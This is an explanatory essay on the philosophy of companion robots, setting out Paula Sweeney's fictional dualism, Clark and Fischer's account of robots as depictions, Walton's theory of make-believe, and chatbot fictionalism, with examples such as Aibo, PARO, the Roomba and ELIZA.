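# Fictional Dualism and Social Robots: Whether People Can Coherently Treat Companion Robots as if They Had Minds

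## Social robots, and the puzzle of treating a machine as a companion

A social robot is one that people interact with socially, whether or not its makers meant them to. A companion robot is a social robot meant to keep someone company. People grow fond of these machines, and the philosopher Paula Sweeney has proposed an account of that fondness called fictional dualism. On this account, the owner projects an imagined character onto the machine and has feelings about the character, while knowing that the machine itself feels nothing. Judging whether this could be right requires knowing roughly what the machines do, why people's behaviour towards them looks puzzling, and what philosophers mean by make-believe.

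### The machines

Four devices are useful reference points. PARO is a robotic seal that blinks, coos and moves; it can recognize some speech but does not talk. Aibo, Sony's robotic dog, barks, wags its tail, sits, lies down, recognizes its name, follows commands and reacts to petting. It also has a battery and an on-off switch at the back of its neck. These details come from *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023), a much-discussed paper by a psychologist and a specialist in human–robot interaction. Pleo is a toy dinosaur from the late 2000s with touch sensors under a rubbery skin. The Roomba is a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that nobody designed as a companion, but some owners name it and talk to it.

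Clark and Fischer reserve the term "social robot" for robots designed to interact with people, which would exclude the Roomba. The wider definition seems more useful here, because feeling sorry for a vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa is odd in much the same way as feeling sorry for a robotic seal, whatever the designers intended.

Companion robots on sale in 2026 can do much more than PARO, largely because many run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. LilMilo, a robot puppy from the Chinese firm Ecovacs, costs $599, according to The Gadgeteer. It has soft fur, touch sensors, a camera in its nose and a body that stays at about 38°C, and GearBrain reports that a built-in language model lets it hold a conversation. Vbot's robot dog BoBo handles perception and movement on board and uses language models in the cloud to understand speech, according to KrASIA's *Vbot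 unveils BoBo, a robotic dog built to live and play*. 1X opened preorders for its humanoid robot, Neo, at $20,000, and Merritt (2026) reports that it can unload a dishwasher, water plants and answer questions. Demand appears to be growing. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面) reported in *消费级小型机器人卖爆了，6月以来AI陪伴机器人销量同比增长超五成* (2026) that sales of AI companion robots since June were more than 50% higher than a year earlier.

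In 2023 Clark and Fischer wrote that few robots were capable of small talk. That has since changed, and the change may matter because the newer robots supply much more of the character. PARO's owner has to make up nearly everything the seal might be thinking, whereas LilMilo's owner hears the robot speak in sentences.

Social robots also overlap with AI companions, the chatbot personas, usually without a body, with which people keep up friendships or romances. Findings about one may not carry over to the other. Mutlu (2020), in *The virtual and the physical*, suggests that people meet a character on a screen roughly as they would a play, with a script and a part for them, but meet a physical robot more as they would an unfamiliar animal, asking what it is and what it wants. The main illustration is a pair of experiments in which people interviewed either an on-screen character or a robot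 for a library job. When the interviewee looked away at humanlike moments, people judged only the robot more thoughtful, and disclosed more about themselves only to the character. Mutlu concedes that flaws in the experiments could explain the difference, so the support for this hypothesis is only suggestive.

### The puzzle

Stanford University's *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* opens with a small dinosaur robot that tilts its head towards a person. The person pats it, and it closes its eyes as if content. When it freezes, the person turns it upside down to check the batteries.

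People are willing to interact with a robot as though it were a real person or animal, but they also recognise that it is a mechanical artifact. Clark and Fischer call this the social artifact puzzle, and say that holding both attitudes looks "self-contradictory, even irrational". They add that the puzzle is practical as well as theoretical. If a robot stops moving, its owner has to decide whether the creature has gone to sleep or the battery has died. If one of its fingers snaps off, it is unclear whether the owner is sad because someone is in pain or because something needs repairing.

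One example shows how fast people can move between the two attitudes. A robot called Smooth brought water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" in English. One of them, called Beth in the paper, said "Cheers" back and lifted her glass, although the robot had no arms to lift one. Her two friends never answered it. A moment later Beth was talking to them about the robot in Danish, still looking at it and smiling, which would have been quite rude if the robot had been a person.

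Some people also confide in robots. Clark and Fischer describe a study of a robot receptionist at a university building, to which visitors typed their questions. About half began with a greeting, and they were more likely to be polite, make small talk and disclose personal information. The rest used the robot more like an information kiosk. On an online forum for owners of Aibo, a robot dog, people wrote of caring about it "as a pal" and counting it as family. But three quarters of the postings used words such as "battery", "toy" or "computer", so the owners had not forgotten that Aibo was a machine.

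### Belief, imagining and pretence

The two attitudes contradict each other only if both are beliefs. Nobody can consistently believe both that Aibo is a dog with feelings and that it is an artifact with none. But a person can believe one thing and imagine another, as readers of novels do.

Imagining something means representing it without the commitment to its truth that belief involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised 2026) describes two usual ways of distinguishing them. First, beliefs are supposed to be true, so someone who learns that his trousers are not on fire has a reason to stop believing that they are, but not to stop imagining it. Second, belief and imagination differ in what they lead people to do. Someone who believes his trousers are on fire will look for water, while someone who only imagines it will normally stay where he is.

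Pretence, in the sense used here, means acting as if something were so. A swindler and a child with a toy tea set both pretend in this sense, but Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Taking the unreal seriously*, distinguish fiction from deception because fiction involves no intention to deceive. They also point out that adults pretend together, for instance in tabletop role-playing games, so pretence is not especially childish.

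Suppose an Aibo stops moving. An owner who believed it was a living dog would be alarmed and might ring a vet. An owner who imagines that it has fallen asleep may lower her voice and tell the children not to wake it, which is pretence. She will then put it on its charger because she believes it is a machine.

Imagining is constrained, however. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, which the encyclopedia recounts, children held a tea party with empty cups. When someone tipped one cup over, the children treated that cup as empty and the others as still full. Within the game, they drew the same conclusion as someone who believed the cups had held tea, but they did not expect the real table to be wet. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler calls this separation between imagined events and real consequences quarantining. It can fail. Someone who has just imagined a monster in the closet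 may hesitate before opening the door, despite knowing that the closet holds only coats.

Children learn early to keep pretense and reality apart. According to Liao and Gendler (2011), in *Pretense and imagination*, even 15-month-olds show little sign of believing that an object really has the features they pretend it has. By three, children can explain that a child can see and stroke a real dog but not a pretend one. That test doesn't work for a robotic dog such as Aibo, which anyone can see and stroke. This is one reason to be careful about extending the reassuring findings on pretend play, most of which concern blocks, dolls and empty cups, to robots.

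Philosophers disagree about how imagining produces pretend behaviour. Some hold that in pretend play, imagining moves people to act much as belief does. Others think the link is less direct, and Peter Langland-Hassan argues that ordinary beliefs, desires and intentions can fully explain pretend play. On his account, a child acts as she does because she wants to play tea parties and believes that this is how to do it. On either view, a person can stroke a robotic seal without believing that it enjoys being stroked, so one cannot infer what the person believes from the stroking alone.

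A dispute over whether imagination and belief are distinct kinds of state could matter more. Susanna Schellenberg has argued that a deeply immersed person, such as an actor lost in a role, partly loses track of the fact that he is imagining and ends up in a state between imagination and belief. Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett reply that a few borderline cases are a poor reason to merge two kinds of state that are otherwise useful to distinguish. If Schellenberg is right, an owner who has talked to the same robot every evening for years might neither fully believe nor merely imagine that it has a mind.

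### Tree stumps and bears

The best-known theory of make-believe is in the philosopher Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). Walton was writing mainly about art, and argued that novels, paintings and films work the same way as children's games. The standard example is a game in which tree stumps count as bears.

Merel Semeijn, in the proceedings of the European Society for Aesthetics (2023), goes through the game step by step. Two boys, Gregory and Eric, are in a garden and agree to pretend that stumps are bears. The stumps are props, real things whose features determine what the players are to imagine. The agreement gives the boys a rule that they are to imagine a bear wherever there is a stump. Walton calls this kind of rule a principle of generation. There is a stump to Gregory's left, so the boys are to imagine a bear there. This makes it true in the game, or "fictional"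 in Walton's vocabulary, that a bear is standing to his left, although neither boy believes that one is.

Suppose there is another stump behind a bush, and neither boy notices it. On Walton's theory, there is still a bear behind the bush in the game, because the rule covers every stump, seen or unseen. Something can therefore be true in the game without anyone having it in mind. Sedivy (2021), in *The Reach of Make-Believe*, describes this as a kind of objectivity, since the prop and the rules determine what is fictional, rather than any player's choice.

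Semeijn doubts that this is always the right result. Suppose the boys must also paralyse every bear, by touching it, before some imaginary ducklings come through the garden. They touch all the stumps they can see and go home thinking they have succeeded. On Walton's theory, the bear behind the bush then kills the ducklings without either boy ever knowing. Many people find that hard to accept, and Semeijn explores a version of the theory in which a prop counts only if its existence is common belief among the players (each believes in it, each believes that the others do, and so on). Walton has also weakened the original theory since, and now holds that a requirement to imagine something is necessary but not sufficient for its being true in the fiction. Both versions keep the basic mechanism of props and rules.

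That mechanism fits robots fairly well. The first Aibos had eyes that turned green to signal happiness and red to signal sadness. In Walton's terms, the eyes are part of a prop, and the rule is to imagine a sad dog when they are red. The owner cannot simply decide the dog's mood, just as Gregory cannot wish away a stump. If the eyes turn red in an empty room, it is true in the game that the dog is sad, even though nobody is imagining it (Semeijn's worry would apply here too). Sedivy also notes that Walton distinguishes things whose function is to be props, such as novels, from things that players use as props on the spot. Aibo is a prop of the first kind, while the Roomba, like the stump, is one of the second.

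Players are also part of the game. Walton (1992), in *Make-Believe and Its Role in Pictorial Representation and the Acquisition of Knowledge*, discusses a painting of children playing on a broken-down stagecoach, some of them as the horses. One boy, whom Walton names Rodney, holds the reins. Rodney imagines driving the coach himself, not merely that somebody is driving it, and his real shouts count in the game as shouts to the horses. His excitement is real too, and so is the swelling feeling in his chest, which he imagines to be pride in his responsibility for the passengers. He is not really proud of that responsibility, because he knows he does not have it. We can ask whether an owner's tenderness towards a robot is like this, and whether such feelings make sense at all. This is a version of what philosophers call the paradox of fiction.

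A robot is obviously unlike the stump, which does nothing, so the boys have to supply all of the bear's behaviour. A robot acts without waiting for its owner, reacts to its owner and, if it runs on a language model, produces sentences that neither the owner nor the manufacturer wrote. Walton's definition of a prop does not exclude any of this, but nearly all the examples that make the theory attractive involve things that keep still.

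### What people do, whether it makes sense, and whether it is good

Even if people could relate to robots through make-believe, they might not actually do so. Psychological studies can in principle settle the question. Byron Reeves, a communication researcher at Stanford, thinks that many reactions to robots happen within milliseconds, like a jump of fright at a film, and that imagination and interpretation describe only the slower thoughts that follow. Clark and Fischer reply that people also grasp depictions quickly and don't have to immerse themselves afresh at every step.

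Studies cannot settle whether the attitude is rational. A philosopher might show that it is coherent to care about an imagined dog while knowing that the robot runs on a battery, even if most owners do something else, such as half-believing in the dog. Or nearly everyone might make-believe, and doing so might still be confused. Fischer says of the depiction model that "We don't need to assume they are lonely or irrational or confused". That is a fair reply to anyone who infers confusion merely from the fact that people talk to robots, but it does not establish that no user is confused.

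Even if people can coherently treat robots as if they had minds, doing so can be risky, so whether to encourage it is a separate question. Fischer gives the example of a robot mathematics tutor. A parent may know that the tutor is a machine but still overestimate what it can do because it comes across as a competent adult. Fischer advises against leaving a child alone with it, because it will not notice if the child is choking or climbing over the balcony.

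## Fictional dualism: a machine with an imagined character

Fictional dualism began as an answer to the question of whether people's attachment to robots is a reason to give robots moral or legal protection. Some writers think it is, but Sweeney (2021) argued in *A fictional dualism model of social robots* that it is not. She also wanted to avoid the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's opposite conclusion, that designers should stop giving robots the humanlike features that people get attached to.

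Sweeney considers it indisputable that people have feelings for robots. Cynthia Breazeal, who developed the robot Kismet at MIT, reported "a sharp sense of loss" on parting from it. The US military tested an insect-like robot that lost a leg when it set off a land mine and then kept searching on its remaining legs. The robot was working as intended, but the colonel in charge called the test inhumane and stopped it because he could not stand watching the burned machine drag itself forward on its last leg.

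People also get attached to bicycles and wedding rings, and feel sad when something happens to them. But they do not feel empathy for a ring, and Sweeney suggests that empathy distinguishes people's reactions to robots. She therefore sets aside cases in which someone empathises with a robot they have also owned for a long time. This simplifies the argument, but it leaves out the typical long-term owner of a companion robot, who presumably feels both empathy and attachment.

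Several writers, including Kate Darling, who has argued for protecting social robots in law, make sense of this empathy by comparing robots with animals. Sweeney objects that two things can prompt the same feeling without being alike in any way that matters morally. The colonel might feel exactly the same about a mine-detecting dog that lost a leg and still put the dog and the robot in different categories. Fictional dualism is meant to explain both why the feelings are so similar and why the categories differ.

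### The overlay

Sweeney calls the imagined character, with its beliefs, preferences and feelings, a fictional overlay. The way the robot moves, looks and sounds encourages people to imagine this character, but the character is not part of the robot in the way that its battery is.

Sweeney thinks robots encourage people "not simply to anthropomorphise but to engage in character creation". Someone who remarks that the Roomba "wants" to get past a chair leg has attributed a single mental state to it, whereas on her view someone who chats to it has imagined a character who would welcome the conversation. She does not say how much imagining it takes to make a character, and some of her own cases seem to involve very little. The colonel, for example, may have imagined only that the mine robot was in pain.

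Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, describes the overlay as "entirely response-dependent", meaning it exists only because someone creates it in response to the robot's features. It seems to follow that a Roomba has no overlay for someone who sees only a vacuum cleaner. Two people in a household could also give the same Roomba different characters, one plucky and one dim, and neither would be wrong.

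This is quite different from Walton's theory, on which the imaginary dog is sad whenever the Aibo's eyes are red, even if nobody is in the room. If the overlay depends entirely on somebody's response, there is no sad dog when nobody is there. The 2021 paper does not cite Walton, and it uses a looser notion of fiction, with no rules that a user could get wrong.

"Entirely" seems too strong for robots that talk. Suppose a robot puppy tells its owner that it missed her, and she still imagines it as indifferent to her. She seems to have overlooked something, like a reader who thinks Anna Karenina is happy. Sweeney's earlier description fits this case better. In the 2021 paper, the robot's makers depict a "base" for the character, intentionally or not, and the user builds the rest.

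### Between a novel and a teddy bear

The base matters to Sweeney's comparison of robots with more familiar fictions, which uses a scale from passive to active character engagement. The more of the character the audience has to supply, the more active the engagement.

Reading a novel is passive in the sense that the author has settled what the character says and does, so readers can interpret but have little to invent. The most basic form of active engagement is a child's play with a teddy bear. The child imagines that the bear has a mental life and makes it a confidant and playmate. The bear contributes only its appearance, which may guide her somewhat.

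Sweeney places robots between the two, in what she calls an "unfamiliar hybrid situation". The Roomba's makers supply a disc that moves by itself, and PARO's makers supply a more sophisticated combination of movement, feel and sound. The user has to work out what the Roomba is trying to achieve or what kind of creature PARO is. Most adults are used to following characters in books and films, so Sweeney thinks that making up part of a character for an object that moves about the room is new to them.

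Sweeney's main examples do not talk. A robot with a language model belongs nearer the novel, because what it says fills in much of its personality. But it also responds to what people say to it, which neither Anna Karenina nor a teddy bear does. The scale does not capture this difference, which seems to be a large part of why people find robots so engaging. In a footnote, Sweeney mentions a related concern. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, worries that a robot, unlike a stuffed toy, presents itself to a child as something that can feel. If so, the child may believe that the robot has feelings rather than imagine that it does, and the comparison with the teddy bear would be misleading.

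### The Roomba under the sofa

Suppose a Roomba gets stuck under the sofa and its owner feels sorry for it. This is Sweeney's simplest case.

The machine is running but getting nowhere. If it stays there long enough, it may overheat, which would damage it. It does not mind, because it has no wants or feelings.

In the fiction, a character wants something, perhaps to finish the carpet, and cannot do it. Sweeney says that the owner feels pity because the overlay "has needs and desires that are being frustrated". The machine's predicament prompts her pity, but she pities the character, so she is not mistaken about the vacuum cleaner. Her pity is real even though the frustrated desires exist only in her imagination, just as a reader can feel real pity for Anna Karenina.

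The owner will probably reach under the sofa and pull the Roomba out, but this shows very little about what she was thinking, since she would do the same if she were worried only about the motor. The two concerns lead to different behavior in odder cases. For example, she might leave the Roomba switched off on Sundays so that it can rest, although the machine gains nothing from resting. If this is a household joke, fictional dualism describes her well. If she would feel guilty about making it work on a Sunday, she is letting an imagined character make demands on her, and Sweeney holds that people do not normally let fictions do that.

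### Toggling

Sweeney says that people can "toggle" between seeing the robot as a fictional being with feelings and seeing it as a manufactured product. Toggling is supposed to let people have the benefits of attachment without the moral consequences. PARO's owner can give in to her affection for a while and then remind herself that she made up the inner life she has been responding to. Sweeney compares her to a viewer who is devastated when a favourite film character dies, and who gets back to normal life by remembering that the character was not a real person.

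It is not entirely clear whether the two ways of seeing the robot alternate or occur at the same time. "Toggle" suggests that they alternate, like the duck and the rabbit in the ambiguous drawing. But in the paper on trust, Sweeney says that people who engage emotionally with a robot are "at the same time" aware that its behaviour is a façade. The most charitable interpretation is probably that people know this throughout, and that toggling is a shift of attention towards or away from that knowledge.

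Sweeney admits that the shift can be difficult. People who interact with a robot "can easily stop seeing it for what it is", and tend to treat the character as an inherent part of the object, as a child does with a toy. Once the two are intertwined in someone's imagination, it "requires some effort to separate them". A year later she sounded more optimistic, writing that people are aware "on brief reflection" that the robot has no attitudes. Both remarks could be true if people can easily separate the two when they stop to think, but seldom stop. The admission matters because a user who could no longer separate the character from the machine would be hard to distinguish from one who believed the machine had feelings.

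One of Sweeney's examples shows how closely seeing a robot as a machine and seeing it as a character can mix. At a workshop, Darling and a colleague gave people Pleo dinosaurs to play with and then asked them to tie up, strike and "kill" them. Most refused to hurt the robots. One participant took out her Pleo's battery, and later admitted sheepishly that she had wanted to "spare it the pain". She used what she knew about the machine to help the character, so it is hard to say which way she saw it.

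### From fiction to no rights

Sweeney does not number her premises, but her argument about rights comes to this:

1. When people feel empathy for a social robot, they feel it for a fictional character that they have projected onto the machine.
2. Empathy for a fictional character is no reason to grant rights.
3. So the empathy that people feel for social robots is no reason to grant robots rights.

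The conclusion does not rule out that robots might deserve rights for some other reason, and Sweeney says that future technology could change the situation. It also does not rule out that cruelty to robots might make people crueller to each other, though she disputes this on separate grounds.

She supports the second premise by arguing that people already have strong feelings about fictional characters but draw no such consequences from them. Audiences cry in cinemas, yet hardly anyone wants a law to stop screenwriters from hurting their characters. Sweeney notes that films carry age ratings, but those protect the children who watch. Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, adds that such feelings pass quickly. People leave the cinema in tears and are laughing about it minutes later, and even when a character stays with them longer, they don't base life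 decisions on their empathy for it.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that feelings pass quickly. A film lasts two hours, but someone may keep an Aibo for years. Sweeney says only that she doubts the research shows lasting distress in people who watch someone damage a robot, which is different from losing one's own. But the second premise doesn't depend on how long the feeling lasts. Even forty years of grief for Anna Karenina would give nobody a reason to grant her rights, because she does not exist.

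An opponent might agree that the imagined character has no rights but object that the robot is real and people can break it. Sweeney accepts that teenagers who pull the limbs off a robot are destroying something, whereas a villain who stabs James Bond in a novel damages no real object. Some of the distress that onlookers feel is therefore just dislike of destruction, which people also feel when someone smashes the windows of a house due for demolition. In the paper on indirect harm, Sweeney argues that there is nobody to wrong, because the machine has no agency, so people cannot harm it in the sense that matters, and the character is a fiction.

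The first premise is the weakest. It explains how a sane adult can feel strongly for a robot while knowing that the robot feels nothing, and it likens this to something people do all the time with books and films. But it is a claim about what goes on in people's minds, and the studies that Sweeney cites show only that people become attached to robots, not that they invent characters for them. The colonel would have behaved the same way if he had winced at the sight of something limping, or if part of him had believed that the robot was suffering.

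Another of Sweeney's footnotes raises a different difficulty. She wonders whether people also fictionalise animals, by giving them motives and emotions that bear little resemblance to their real psychology. Suppose a girl imagines that her gerbil is planning to run away to sea, and pities it for its thwarted ambitions when it gets trapped in its tube. Her pity is for a fictional character, just as the Roomba owner's is. But the gerbil may well be frightened, and it has whatever moral claims gerbils have. So we can't tell whether something has moral claims of its own from the fact that someone's empathy is for a fictional version of it.

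The argument is only about what empathy can justify, so this does not refute it. But it suggests that the argument depends less on the overlay than it seems to. The Roomba differs from the gerbil because it has no inner life and so cannot be frightened, and Sweeney more or less agrees. She accepts that it still matters whether a robot has an inner life, and says that because current robots lack one, people can enjoy them without conferring rights on them.

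Sweeney could even give up the first premise and keep her conclusion about rights. If the colonel briefly mistook the robot for a suffering animal, his empathy rested on a mistake, which is not much of a reason to grant rights either. But she would lose her defence of the people who have these feelings. She wants to explain attachment to robots without dismissing it as "irrational, overly sentimental or dangerous", and she can't easily do that if the attachment depends on an error.

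The comparison with fiction does help against one group of opponents. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has suggested remaining agnostic about what "really" goes on in a machine and looking instead at how it appears to people and how they interact with it. Pointing out that the robot has no feelings doesn't answer him, since he has set that question aside. But people regularly respond to the appearance of suffering in fiction without thinking that anyone has a claim on them. Coeckelbergh would need to explain why robots are different, perhaps because people live with them.

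*Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025), a paper in *Philosophical Psychology*, concludes that treating chatbots as interactive fictions gives some insight into how people deal with them but does not resolve the ethical concerns. That seems true of robots too, because even if robots have no rights, it does not follow that it is good for people to love them.

### Description, metaphysics or recommendation

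Sweeney uses the name "fictional dualism" for three claims that are easy to confuse: a description of what users do, an account of what social robots are, and a recommendation for how to think about them.

She describes this most clearly when discussing the Roomba and PARO, writing that as people engage with a robot, "we create for it both a fictional character and a fictional mental life". Her staff page at the University of Aberdeen summarises the theory as the proposal that people's emotional response to social robots is closer in kind to their response to fiction than to persons. This claim is more cautious than the first premise above, because a response could be closer to one than to the other without being quite like either.

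But Sweeney also presents fictional dualism as a "theory of the metaphysics of social robots", on which the object and its overlay are "distinct entities". If an overlay exists only because somebody has responded to the robot in a certain way, then this metaphysical claim depends on whether people do respond that way. For a technician who sees a faulty motor, there is just the machine. For a small child who sincerely believes that the Pleo is alive, there is a machine and a false belief, and it is doubtful whether that belief counts as a fiction.

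Sweeney introduces her model of social robots as a recommendation: "I propose that we conceive of them as mechanical objects with fictional overlays". She later considers the objection that different ways of thinking about the same object cannot make a moral difference. She replies that in this case they can, because social robots are new and it is arguably "up to us to determine how to categorise these entities". Her reasons for preferring the fictional category are largely practical. PARO comforts people who could not look after a living animal. If it had an animal's rights, someone would have to check that its owners were not abusing it, and it would probably become useless for its purpose.

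The argument about rights works only if people actually think of their robots as fictional characters. If they ought to but mostly don't, the first premise is false, although the recommendation might still be good advice. The recommendation also fits awkwardly with the metaphysics. If the choice of category is up to us, a society that decided to treat robots like pets would be making an inconvenient choice rather than a mistake. Sweeney could reply that the facts about what is inside a robot limit the choice, but then those facts, rather than anything about fiction, seem to rule out rights.

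Malle and Zhao (2023), in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, criticize Clark and Fischer for the same ambiguity. They say Clark and Fischer sometimes make a philosophical claim, that robots are depictions of social agents, and sometimes a psychological one, that people conceive of robots as depictions.

### What the 2023 book adds

Sweeney (2023), in *Social Robots*, developed the theory at book length. The book keeps the central idea and has chapters on moral consideration, trust and indirect harm, the subjects of the three papers. Its summary puts more weight on the benefits of attachment to robots, describing it as "a natural continuation of our relationship to fiction" and life-enhancing. Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who has also written on robot ethics, says in an endorsement that Sweeney considers it a "category mistake" to give robots moral consideration. That sounds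 more like a claim about what robots are than advice on how to classify them.

The main addition seems to be a chapter on identity. Sweeney claims that only fictional dualism lets us count social robots as distinct persons even when they share a collective mind. Suppose a company runs all the robots in its care homes from one central system, so whatever one robot learns, the others know too. If we count minds, or whatever robots have in place of minds, there is only one. If we count bodies, there may be hundreds, but that doesn't explain why a resident would be upset to get a different unit back from the repair shop.

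Under fictional dualism, we can count characters as well as machines. In the paper on trust, Sweeney imagines having a PARO called Snowy, who makes her laugh and appears to care about her health. Although every PARO is the same product, only hers has the character of Snowy. On the account of identity, robots presumably count as different persons because their users have given them different characters.

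The account applies less clearly to a robot with many users. A PARO robot seal on a dementia ward might have twenty users, and if each creates their own overlay, the one robot could have twenty characters. Perhaps the residents and staff talk about it enough to settle on a single character, but then the character depends on the group's agreement rather than on each individual's response. "Person" is also a surprising word for something that deserves no moral consideration, though Sweeney may mean it in the sense in which a novel has persons in it.

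According to a review of the book in *Choice*, Sweeney also thinks that developers have an obligation to be very clear about what their robots can do and about any changes to them, and that people must develop a background awareness that robots cannot have feelings for them. The papers mostly assume that users already have this awareness. If users still have to develop it, fictional dualism partly describes how people would relate to robots once they had learned to do so properly.

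Sweeney (2026), in *Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision*, has since extended the model from robots to conversational AI that offers psychological support, which usually has no physical body for a user to interpret.

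## Similar accounts: robots as depictions and chatbots as fictional characters

Several accounts are similar to fictional dualism. Clark and Fischer think people interpret a social robot as a depiction of a person or animal, much as they interpret a puppet. Some philosophers have argued that chatbots are fictional characters, and their arguments are also relevant to companion robots that talk.

### Asimo kicks a ball

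Clark and Fischer use "depiction" to mean something that represents a physical scene by looking, sounding or feeling like it. Their example is Michelangelo's *David*. The base scene is a piece of Carrara marble, just over five metres tall, in a gallery in Florence. The depiction proper is part of this marble, seen by visitors as a statue of a man. The scene depicted is the biblical David getting ready to fight Goliath, which visitors use the statue to imagine. A visitor could point and say "That is marble", "That is a statue" or "That is David", and refer to something different each time.

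Visitors also have to know which features of the marble depict David. They use its shape to learn about his body, but they don't conclude that he was five metres tall, and they ignore the pigeon droppings. The label also helps them interpret the statue. If it read "Apple picker", they would presumably see the stone in the figure's hand as a piece of fruit.

The standard robot example is Asimo, Honda's humanoid. The base is a machine of metal, plastic and sensors. Some of its shapes, movements and sounds resemble a person's, and these make it a prop. The character is a male, humanlike being named Asimo. The machine, prop and character correspond part by part, though incompletely. A motorised strut in the machine serves as the prop's leg, which stands for the character's leg. But the hinges in the machine's knees depict nothing, and people work out that the character can talk even though the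 prop has no mouth.

Suppose a man called Ben is kicking a soccer ball back and forth with Asimo. Clark and Fischer describe this as two layers of activity. In layer 1, the prop moves its foot and propels the ball towards Ben. In layer 2, the character kicks the ball to him. Ben uses what he perceives in layer 1 to guide what he imagines in layer 2.

They call Ben's absorption in layer 2 *engagement*. He also has to understand that the robot is a depiction and roughly how it relates to the character, which they call *appreciation*. Theatre audiences do both when they are horrified that Hamlet kills Polonius but don't call an ambulance for the actor.

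Someone can appreciate a depiction without engaging with it. In one experiment, people had to direct an Aibo along a complicated route, and the robot began by saying "Yes, hello. How are you?" One participant laughed and returned the greeting. Another paused for two seconds and said "Go straight." He presumably understood the greeting but didn't want to play along.

Clark and Fischer also hold that engagement requires some appreciation that the robot is a depiction. This seems true of Ben, but less obviously true in general. A person who sincerely took Asimo for a living being could kick the ball back just as happily. On Clark and Fischer's account, this person would not be engaging with a depiction, even though the game might look the same to an observer.

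Playing with Asimo also differs from watching *Hamlet* in where the imagined events happen. The play's audience imagines being transported to medieval Denmark, where they can watch but not intervene. With puppets and robots, people imagine that the character is present in their own place and time. In 1964, for example, Candice Bergen talked to Charlie McCarthy, her father Edgar's ventriloquist dummy, as if he were someone in the room with her. When Charlie asked her to go dancing, she replied, "Great idea! We can do the watusi."

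An imported character can do real things, whereas Hamlet cannot harm anyone in the audience. The ball that rolls towards Ben is real, and if Asimo were good enough, he could play in a real match and score.

This fills a gap in the comparison with tree stumps and bears, since the stumps never did anything. But it also makes the pretence harder to keep separate from reality. The table stays dry when children spill imaginary tea, but if Asimo kicks the ball through a window, the window breaks both in the game and outside it.

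### Designers, users and owners

The depiction account and fictional dualism differ most clearly over who creates the character. Clark and Fischer hold that the robot's makers mainly do. The makers design how the robot looks and moves, and they usually say what it is meant to be, such as a dog or a tutor. Users then learn the details over time, much as they get to know a stranger. Sweeney holds that the makers supply a base and the user creates the character.

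If two people disagree about whether the family's Aibo is fond of children, Sweeney's view implies that each may have made up a different dog, whereas the depiction account implies that at least one may be misreading the dog that Sony designed. The depiction account seems closer to how people would argue about it, for example by pointing out that the Aibo always wags its tail when a child comes in.

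The example of the Roomba favours Sweeney's account. Nobody at the manufacturer meant it to depict an animal, so an owner who thinks of it as a determined little creature is not recognising anyone's intention. Clark and Fischer could say that she is using the vacuum cleaner as a prop of her own, but then she is creating most of the fiction herself, as Sweeney says.

It is less clear that Clark and Fischer disagree with Sweeney about whether people alternate between the two ways of seeing a robot. Clark and Fischer say people switch perspectives quickly, as Beth did when she turned from the robot to her friends, but they also say people engage with the character *while* appreciating the prop. This fits the reading of Sweeney's "toggling" as a shift of attention.

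The depiction account also gives a reason to prefer this reading. Speech and movement vanish as soon as they happen, so people have to imagine what the character is doing while they perceive what the prop is doing. If Ben first watched the machine and then switched to imagining the kick, the ball would already be past him.

Sweeney distinguishes the machine from the character. Clark and Fischer also distinguish the prop, which is useful for describing certain complaints. An owner who says that her robot puppy's whine sounds fake probably means that the robot depicts whining badly, and is not talking about its circuits or accusing the puppy of faking.

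The distinction may also explain some odd answers in interviews. In one study, many of the children and teenagers said both that the robot Robovie had feelings and that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer suggest that "Robovie" meant the character in the question about feelings and the artifact in the question about selling. This is reasonable, but one participant said "he's half living, half not", which sounds at least as much like uncertainty about what Robovie was.

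Finally, Clark and Fischer compare robots to employees to explain who is responsible for what a robot does. If a server at a bakery cheats a customer, the customer blames the server but holds the bakery legally responsible. Similarly, a student may blame a robot tutor for its mistakes but hold the school or the robotics company responsible. If Asimo dented Ben's car, Ben would seek damages from whoever was responsible for Asimo.

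The comparison is imperfect because the server is a person the bakery can dismiss and the customer can sue, while blaming the tutor seems to be part of the pretence. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison. If a puppet knocks over a vase, the puppeteer has to pay for it, whether or not the puppet resembles an employee.

Sweeney's account makes it harder to say what a company is responsible for. If users create the characters, the company seems responsible for the machine but not for what users imagine about it. That is reasonable when a PARO owner decides that the robot seal is jealous of the cat, but it would be too lenient if the company sold a robot that said it was jealous.

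### How a chatbot's words get their meaning

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) arrives at the idea of make-believe through the philosophy of language. On several standard theories, a chatbot's sentences mean nothing. Some require a speaker who intends to communicate, and others require one who follows conventions and could have done otherwise. Still others require the right causal or social links between a speaker's words and what they refer to, and it is doubtful that a chatbot has them. But people learn things from chatbots. Someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and is told "Ouagadougou" seems to have learned something.

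Mallory's solution is that the words are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". The text is a prop in Walton's sense, and users are to imagine that a fictional speaker has produced it. Props don't need anyone's intentions behind them. Walton imagined cracks in a rock that happened to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears, and pointed out that people could enjoy the story though nobody wrote it.

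Mallory uses another of Walton's distinctions to explain how people learn from this. In content-oriented make-believe, people care about the story itself, while in prop-oriented make-believe they use the story to learn about something real. For example, a person who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites others to imagine Italy as a boot to tell them where Crotone is. Similarly, a person who asks Siri when a film starts uses make-believe to find out the actual time.

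The main example is ELIZA, a simple program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that played a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's remarks into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Mallory thinks it unlikely that the secretary believed the program was an intelligent being. If she had, she would presumably have thought she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. It is more plausible that she was playing at therapy, typing about personal matters, and did not want a colleague to watch.

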